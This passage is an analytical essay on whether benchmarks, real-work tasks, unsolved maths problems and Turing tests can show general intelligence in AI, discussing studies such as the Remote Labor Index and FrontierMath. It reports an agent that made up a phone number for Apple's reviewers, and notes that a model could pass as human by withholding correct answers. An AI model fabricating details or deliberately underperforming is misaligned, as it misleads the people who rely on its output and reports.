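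Kearns suspected that the general factor mainly reflected model size. To check, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

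### Ability, size or training

Differences in model size can create a correlation between test scores, much as differences in age create one between height and vocabulary among schoolchildren. Across a whole primary school, taller children know more words because older children are taller and better read, but within a single class, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Likewise, if two tests are easier for large models, their scores will correlate across a pool of very small and very large models.

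Kearns's results are too weak to support the conclusion that the general factor is illusory and that size explains it best. Size explained less than half of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. The dominant factor did break up in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size and uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores, but the curve probably caused this, not the adjustment for size. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation in that model, and for 41%, 37% and 14% in a version that used the same curve and left size out. The preferred model also didn't beat an existing method at predicting scores on unseen tasks by more than chance could explain.

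An effect of size also doesn't rule out a common ability. Older children know more than younger ones, and larger models may likewise be better at most kinds of thinking. The usefulness of a short battery depends on whether high scores on some tests predict high scores on others among models of similar size. Kearns's figures suggest that they do, moderately, at least for multiple-choice questions and the open models of early 2025.

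Common training targets could produce the remaining correlation. A company that trains a model for mathematics, programming and science will raise all three scores, even if the skills are unrelated. Companies that spend more on training will do this more thoroughly. Kearns adjusted for size but not for what developers trained their models to do.

Shared ancestry could have a similar effect. Many public models are modified versions of the same few originals and inherit their strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results.

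Experiments could help separate these explanations. If researchers trained a model on mathematics alone and it also became better at planning a journey, the two skills would seem to depend on a shared ability. Tests unknown to developers would also help, because a common ability should raise scores on them and a common training target shouldn't. In the ten-test example, the ten passes are good evidence of general intelligence if a broad ability explains them, but they may be no stronger evidence than one pass if common training targets do.

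Even strong correlations between tests can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, and a score that is the same for every model can't correlate with anything. A factor analysis of such models might find a strong general factor without showing that an essential ability was missing.

### The average and the weakest score

Suppose a system gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on storing memories, for an average of 90%. If 80 of every 100 tasks in an office job depend on something the worker learned on an earlier day, this system can do at most 20 of them. A system that scores 90% on every ability has the same average, but no missing ability keeps it from attempting all 100. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about a system with a score of 90% and "amnesia", and recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the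 total.

Fourati wants the total itself to reflect such gaps. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far this is allowed:

score = (average of *s*<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s* is the score for each ability. If a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, the formula gives the ordinary average, 62.5, when *p* is 1. The result approaches 50 as *p* approaches 0, and is 40 when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches 25, the lower score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give).

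The 24% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. When *p* is zero or negative, a single zero among the abilities makes the whole score zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% instead raises the final score to about 36%, yet no test of memory could distinguish 1% from a millionth. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

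Using only the weakest score would avoid this problem and fit the logic of necessary conditions, but the weakest score is a poor measure of progress. It was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was plainly more capable. It also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. A tone-deaf person would do badly if musical judgement were a separate ability, but would hardly suffer if it were one small part of hearing. Chance also tends to make the weakest score too low. If a system is equally good at ten abilities, the lowest of its ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low, for the same reason that the best of ten variants looks too good.

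It seems better to judge whether a system might be an AGI separately from tracking progress. For that judgment, evaluators could set a minimum for each ability, at a level nearly all working adults reach, and require the system to meet every one. They could still use an average to track progress from one model to the next.

An average also needs weights, and people can reasonably choose very different ones. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities as Hendrycks and colleagues but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor abilities. A system with perfect mental abilities and no body would score 50% on that scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body. Aguilera Briones credits their approach for taking its list of abilities from an existing theory,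 because nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a system fail at it. But the theory doesn't determine the weights or how to adapt the tests for machines, so Aguilera Briones wants people to disclose those choices.

### Whether a list of abilities can be complete

Even a system that met every minimum would be an AGI only if the list of abilities were complete, and the existing lists differ. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities that are in the theory of human intelligence, including smell and touch. They make speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues treat attention and metacognition as separate faculties. Both teams acknowledge that their lists are incomplete, and Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point.

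Factor analysis can't show that a list of abilities is complete, because it finds only those that differ from person to person. Every healthy adult knows that a toy hidden under a cloth still exists. If a test for adults included a question about this, everyone would get it right, so the answers wouldn't correlate with anything. A psychologist would drop the question as useless, but a robot might get it wrong. A list based on differences between people is therefore most likely to miss the abilities that nearly everyone has.

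Burnell and colleagues have some protection against this because they also draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. When a patient has lost an ability that everyone else has, researchers can see that the ability exists. But this works only for abilities that people can lose while keeping others, and that someone has thought to look for.

Even a complete list of abilities wouldn't guarantee that a system could use them together. A developer could build a separate program for each of the ten abilities, producing the kind of grab-bag that worried Goertzel. Burnell and colleagues include their two combined faculties partly for this reason. Aguilera Briones notes that a battery based on the human theory requires a system to have a broad range of abilities but not to transfer them to new conditions.

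We can test a list of faculties even though we can't prove it complete. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks. One way is to take a system that passes the whole battery and give it jobs that most adults can do. If it fails at one, either the list is missing an ability or the system can't combine the ones it has.

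## Tests made of real work and unsolved problems

A whole job can require abilities that no test designer thought to list, and the answer to an unsolved problem can't be in a model's training data. Tests made of real jobs and unsolved problems might therefore come closer to a sufficient condition for general intelligence than a set of short tasks.

### The robot college student

One of the final tests that Goertzel and Wigmore mention is the robot college student, which has to earn a university degree under the same rules as people. A student has to interpret vague essay questions, apply first-year material in the third year, and finish group projects even when teammates don't reply to messages. A system that did all this would be combining abilities over years, whereas a battery of tests usually measures them separately and briefly.

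But a degree is evidence only of what the university grades. If most of the marks come from essays and written exams, a language model that has read the textbooks could earn them without remembering anything from one term to the next, because each essay or exam can be completed independently of the others. Learning from a tutor's criticism over several months would be much better evidence of general intelligence, but it might hardly affect the final grade.

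Adams and colleagues describe a school version that grades more of this. The system joins a real high school class through a virtual world on a big screen, and assessors look at what it learns, how it approaches problems and how it gets on with the other students. The test requires a class, an instructor and possibly hidden staff who transcribe speech and gestures for the system. A university degree would also take years, and companies replace their models every few months, so the system would be obsolete by the time it finished.

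### What realism costs

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and having people study the record of what each agent did. In their first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. A coding benchmark would have required only a working program, but this agent also had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a test of the program alone would not have revealed.

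The experiment cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A larger project, in which Anthropic's agents built a compiler, cost about $20,000. Such tests cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so they are a poor way to rank models, whose results may vary more from run to run than from model to model. Repeating a test a year later doesn't give a clean comparison either, because the agent can find more on the web by then.

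Human help, such as solving a CAPTCHA for the agent, makes it less clear how much the agent did on its own, as an elaborate harness does. Kapoor and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they want early warning of what agents can do at their best. One success is enough for that purpose, but it doesn't show that an agent can be relied on to do the job.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to turn real work into a repeatable test. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, buying samples of past work from freelancers and adding some from elsewhere. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the deliverable a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. All but ten are private.

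Since no program can reliably judge an animation or a floor plan, three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months after the launch, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The newer models also had better harnesses, so we can't credit the whole rise to the models.

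These scores are far lower than METR's time horizons might suggest. METR's most cautious estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of software tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, which is about the length of the median freelance project. Sol has no published automation rate here, but the comparison suggests that ability on long software tasks doesn't carry over fully to other kinds of work of the same length.

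When nearly every project fails, high agreement between evaluators doesn't show that they can recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The ability to recognise acceptable work will matter more as more deliverables come close to the standard. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes per project on average, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

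To make the projects gradable, the researchers also had to give up much of the realism of the work by excluding jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether something succeeded. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform they used. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

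Low scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. The standard comes from hundreds of specialists, and no single person could meet it in every field. An architect would probably fail at most of the animation, audio and game projects, and might well have a lower automation rate than Fable 5. So a high rate isn't a necessary condition of general intelligence. It would be more useful to compare AI systems with individual adults who got the same briefs and some time to learn the software.

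### Two unpublished research questions

Research is even more open-ended, and peer review, the usual way of judging it, is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that were accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by taking the central questions of two human-written NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The other concerned the personas that language models adopt. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus rented processors. The researchers who wrote the original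 submissions then graded the agent's papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On the first question, the agent had tried several ways to detect the change, failed, and concluded that it was undetectable. Repeating this experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar faults.

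Two cases are enough to show that agents can do engineering of this kind, because a single success would show it. The rejections are weaker evidence, because agents that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. But the papers weren't borderline, and the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds.

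The agents' mistakes are more informative than the verdicts, because they look like gaps in ordinary judgement rather than in expertise. Most adults couldn't write a NeurIPS paper in six days, or at all, so a rejection is little evidence against general intelligence. But most adults can keep to a page limit, and both agents exceeded theirs. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Neither started over when its reviews stayed negative, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

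A bug in the harness may have contributed to the failures. It forced the agent's session to restart 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this mattered much, since the run with fewer restarts failed in the same ways.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Mathematics offers hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes 50 exceptionally difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the benchmark, all but two of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems can take experts weeks. A model submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number, and a grader compares the output with the answer on file.

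The problems lasted about 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the scores at both ends, and the others come from Epoch AI's tests:

| Model | Set of problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

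Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the 38% figure, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports the 88% figure.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and each error made it impossible to get credit, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean that it solved about two-thirds of the sound problems, and much of the apparent jump to 88% would have come from the corrections. The corrections still wouldn't explain the whole rise, because the 5% score at launch would equal only about 9% of the sound problems.

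Prior access to the answers is another possible explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. If the solutions had reached its models, the models should have done better on those 28 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that access raised the score.

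So the gain in ability was probably large. But the people who wrote Tier 4 had to know the answers, which limited how hard the problems could be. A model could also get credit for a correct number without being able to prove that it was correct.

### 68 unsolved problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced in September, removes both limits. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some easy and some now central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

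A model has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a computer then checks every step. No stored answer key can exist as long as the problem really is open. The models get an offline library of 476,000 papers, and a forgotten paper could contain a solution, but that is unlikely for problems that specialists have studied closely.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that for ten other results OpenAI announced in August, a mathematician still has to check the statement and judge whether the result matters. Epoch AI used an AI system to translate problems into Lean if they had no Lean version yet, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

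Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report as a score of 3%. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different software. Over all attempts, it reportedly solved five problems at least once:

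| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra found the first two solutions every time, so they weren't luck. The other three all cost more than the $300 limit, so the official score partly reflects the budget. A larger budget didn't help with the remaining problems, as another 172 attempts solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

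A failure may also mean that a model had the right idea but couldn't write it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the proof relied on.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Solutions from outside Epoch AI's official runs don't count towards any model's score. Epoch AI had already complained that companies disclose little about how they get such results, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts or how much money a solution took.

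Published solutions will end up in training data. Epoch AI plans to drop problems that someone solved before a model's training ended and to compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the first problems dropped are presumably the easier ones. If Epoch AI dropped all 17 solved problems today, Astra's official score would fall from 3% to zero, because both problems it solved are among them.

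Solving even one of these problems is remarkable, but almost no human could do it, so it isn't necessary for general intelligence. It isn't sufficient either. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved an eighteenth-century conjecture by Leonhard Euler by having a computer search for four fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. Their program solved an open problem but could do nothing else. Astra is far more capable than that program, but we know this from the other things it can do. Even among current models, the best at mathematics isn't necessarily the best at everything. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

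### Coding activity and finished software

If benchmark scores measure ability at real work, rising scores should lead to more finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

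A human bottleneck could produce these figures even if the AI's code is excellent. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work in a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and that people do everything else at the old speed. The whole job then takes about 77% as long, and releases rise by 30%. These shares are invented, and coding activity isn't the same as coding speed, so the example only illustrates how this could happen.

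Slow adoption could also hold back results. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool, whatever the tool can do. Adoption may be much faster where one person can decide to use AI. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may be because mathematicians have become more willing to admit using AI.

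Still, code review and decisions about what to build may slow down a release partly because AI can't yet do them well enough, and a generally intelligent system should be able to do much of that work. But if people keep a task because they are legally responsible for it or don't yet trust the machine, the delay is no evidence about what the machine can do. Release figures don't distinguish between these cases. It would help to let an AI system make the review decisions for some projects, with people checking the outcomes, and see whether quality suffers.

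### Whether doing most jobs would show generality

Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research whom Adams and colleagues quote, argued in 2005 that a necessary condition for human-level AI is that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. But even if the bottlenecks disappeared and AI did most paid work, it wouldn't follow that a general intelligence existed, because thousands of narrow systems might each do one job.

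OpenAI's economic definition of AGI allows for this because it refers to "systems", in the plural. A large enough collection of narrow systems might therefore count as AGI. Such a collection would greatly affect workers, but it would lack the flexibility that most people mean by general intelligence. Companies also have a strong incentive to build one, because existing jobs are a public test and automating them would be very profitable. Nilsson himself wanted researchers to build general systems that could be taught any job, instead of a special-purpose machine for each.

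Mazeika and colleagues argue that a single AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have. This is plausible, but mostly because of the condition, since a system that hasn't overfitted to existing jobs could by definition cope with others. Their example of electronic calculators suggests a way to check for overfitting. Calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the work those people retrained for. A test could therefore check whether an AI system can learn jobs that didn't exist when its developers trained it, from the same instructions that a new employee gets.

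## Whether the whole record of test results can show general intelligence

No single test has established that a model is generally intelligent, but models have now passed a great many tests. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that the whole record is enough to establish general intelligence, and concludes that AGI already exists.

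### The argument in *Nature*

The four scholars, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, begin with an informal definition: a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth, which means ability in many domains, and depth, which means strong performance within each. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the article at length, and Johnson describes it for the University of California. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

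1. People have general intelligence, although nobody can do everything.
2. We credit other people with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Machines deserve the same treatment.
3. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
4. Current language models have done as much as we ask of people, and often more.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that record.
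6. So if individual people have general intelligence, current models do too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for step 4 into three tiers. The lowest, Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for general intelligence because hardly any human reaches it.

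They reject several other requirements. They say a body isn't necessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. An intelligent system doesn't need its own goals either, since we would call an oracle intelligent even if it only answered questions. They also say slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who reached the same level in a year.

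The chess example contradicts Chollet, who defines intelligence as the speed of learning. Anyone who accepts his definition will reject the argument at this point, whatever the scores are. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics mention human abilities that need a body. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, argues that human-level intelligence is a set of interrelated abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

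Even if we accept the definition, steps 2 and 5 need more support than the rest. Step 3 is correct unless a single factor unrelated to general intelligence could explain passing all the tests.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

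Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to talk to both witnesses at once. If interrogators had been guessing, they would have picked the machine half the time. Over 1,023 games, these were the rates at which they did so:

| Machine | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
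| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They tested the winners again on new participants, so this selection didn't inflate the 73%. But the persona didn't double GPT-4.5's intelligence, so most of the difference between 36% without it and 73% with it must come from style.

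ELIZA's score is even harder to explain if the test measures intelligence. Interrogators took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, for a person about as often as they did GPT-4o, which can do far more.

The interrogators rarely tried to find out what the witnesses could do. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style to explain their verdicts. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake or didn't know something, so a model can do better by withholding correct answers.

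Turing had in mind questions about almost any field of human endeavour. A day-long test with expert interrogators from several fields would be much stronger evidence than five minutes of small talk. Chen and colleagues use the Turing test only for their lowest tier, so their argument doesn't need the 73% result, but without it the argument relies mostly on the expert tier.

### Three objections from Quattrociocchi and colleagues

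In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks are easy to game, that success on tasks is not the same as flexibility, and that very different processes can produce similar outputs.

There is plenty of evidence for the first objection, but gaming can't explain every result. A model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have memorised the proof, and it can't easily pass off a faulty proof as valid when a computer checks every step. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that models' solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős mostly recombine existing techniques, and that some of these problems were still open only because few people had tried them.

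Obscurity is a poor explanation of the results on FrontierMath Erdős, because a specialist chose those problems for their difficulty and interest. The models may be recombining existing techniques, but most human mathematicians also work with existing techniques, so a standard that disqualified a model for this would disqualify most mathematicians too.

New proofs are therefore good evidence of real mathematical ability. They are much weaker evidence of *general* ability, because a company can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and check the answers automatically. The second objection, about flexibility, still applies to a model that got its skill this way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues support this objection partly by citing Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, and slow adoption could keep the gain small even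 if the models were very capable.

Their third objection uses a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason as people do. A more recent study compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

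Both examples show that a narrow set of outputs can mislead. But they don't establish Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that we can learn nothing about the underlying process from behaviour. The models' overconfidence is itself behaviour, and the researchers found it by looking at more than the final rating. We would soon discover a pigeon's limits by giving it a different task. The examples are a reason to test more widely, which someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues could accept.

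### A record that developers helped to choose

In an inference to the best explanation, we accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. The inference depends on how the evidence was collected and which hypotheses we consider.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally intelligent system can do 95% of the kinds of mental work that people do, and that a patchy system can do only 60%. If an outsider picks 20 kinds at random, the general system will manage all of them about 36% of the time, and the patchy one about once in 27,000 tries. Twenty successes would then multiply the odds of general intelligence by nearly 10,000. But if the developer picks 20 kinds of work that its system does well, either system will have a perfect record, so the 20 successes won't change the odds.

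Outsiders design and run many of the tests, but developers decide which scores to advertise, and they know while training a model which tests will attract attention. Expert-level tests are especially vulnerable to this influence. Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions have clear answers and plenty of practice material, and success on them is impressive, so a company would choose them as targets whether or not its model could do most of what people do.

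A fair record must also include failures. In March 2026, a month after the article appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people can learn without instructions. At the time, broad but uneven skill explained the whole record better than general intelligence did, because it accounted for both the medals and this failure.

Chen and colleagues can answer that people's abilities are uneven too. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doesn't think such a condition means a person lacks general intelligence. This comparison is a good reason not to require every ability. But we know a lot about what these patients can still do outside the clinic, whereas much of what we know about a model comes from tests.

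The case for general intelligence is stronger now than it was in February 2026, because GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 using its developer's own harness. But this later result doesn't show that the evidence was sufficient when Chen and colleagues published.

### The lookup-table machine

Step 2 of the argument is that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge people. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that behaves perfectly and has no intelligence.

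Block's machine takes part in typed conversations of limited length, say an hour. Only so many characters can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers write and store every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds one that begins with the three lines so far and prints the fourth. It repeats this until the time runs out.

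The machine would pass any Turing test of that length, but it only searches a list. Any intelligence its answers show belongs to the programmers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the same objection on Daily Nous, concludes that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, or even a criterion for it. He is right in principle. A machine with a large enough list would pass any test made only of typed questions and answers, so passing such a test can't be sufficient for general intelligence.

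In practice nobody could build the table. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible messages of 100 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but if even 10<sup>30</sup> of them made sense, an interrogator could send 10<sup>120</sup> different sequences of four messages, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

A real language model is far too small to store a reply for every possible conversation, as the lookup table does. If it responds sensibly to messages that nobody has sent before, it must be working out at least some of its replies. The lookup table therefore gives us almost no reason to think a real model's good answers come from storage alone. It is a better objection to short tests with predictable questions, because a table for those could fit on an ordinary computer.

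Maudlin thinks the table's size is irrelevant. He says that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, how big such a system must be is an open question, and that language models show it needn't be bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about. We know that the table is unintelligent because we know how it works. We would need similar knowledge of a language model to call it unintelligent.

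His other argument is better. You can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but if you learn that many people have been making convincing imitations, you should look more closely. When a person gives a clever answer, we know that a human brain produced it, and we know roughly what that involves from our own case. We don't know this about a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text. The two cases start from different probabilities, so it isn't prejudice to want more evidence from the machine.

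Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes much further, arguing that computers can only simulate intelligence, however well they perform, because they process symbols according to their physical form and not their meaning. Stage magicians, likewise, can only simulate magic, because we know that their methods are ordinary tricks. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what best explains the test scores, since we already know the answer from how computers work.

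If Feser is right about meaning, no benchmark could show that a machine is intelligent. But a commenter on his post asked whether there is any specific thing that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence in his sense. If there isn't, his argument doesn't contradict claims about what AI systems can do, and most definitions of AGI require only that a system have certain abilities.

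### Pseudointelligence

Whether a machine can pass for intelligent depends on who is checking. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) makes this part of a mathematical definition based on pseudorandomness, an idea from computer science. A source of numbers is pseudorandom relative to a particular observer if that observer can't tell it from a truly random one. A coin toss, for example, is random enough to settle who goes first in a game, but not if one player has sensors that track the coin and a computer that can predict how it will land.

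Murty and colleagues replace the random source with a capability, such as answering questions as a person would. An evaluator puts a series of questions to something that may be either the model or the real capability, and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell them apart is

distinction = |P(accepts the model) − P(accepts the real thing)|

where *P* stands for probability. If the distinction is no greater than some small number *ε*, the evaluator can't tell them apart at that level. The full definition applies to a system that learns. The system and the evaluator each train on separate examples of a capability, and the system is pseudointelligent if, for every capability on a list, the trained evaluator very probably can't distinguish the trained model from the real thing.

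*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier test that illustrates the measure. Each interrogator talked to only one witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. The distinction is therefore 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and 45 for ELIZA. Despite the paper's title, these interrogators could tell GPT-4 from a person to some extent, though not well.

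A more skilful evaluator would do better. In the 2025 study, the most accurate interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its instructions. The finding that people can't tell GPT-4.5 from a human therefore partly reflects the fact that the interrogators had only five minutes and mostly made small talk.

Murty and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a model is intelligent should name the evaluator the claim relies on, and that evaluators need more resources as models get more resources. A fixed benchmark is a weak evaluator by this standard, because its questions are set in advance and don't depend on the model's answers. Chen and colleagues' argument would be more persuasive if they said which weaknesses the most determined evaluators had looked for and failed to find.

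However, whether a model could do a week's work without help does not depend on who tests it, even though our evidence about the model does. The slogan that intelligence is "in the eye of the evaluator" therefore seems too strong. The framework also lets evaluators see only a model's answers, so Block's machine would fool every evaluator who kept to its time limit. Someone who could open up the machine would immediately see its list of stored answers.

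### ConceptARC and the rules behind the answers

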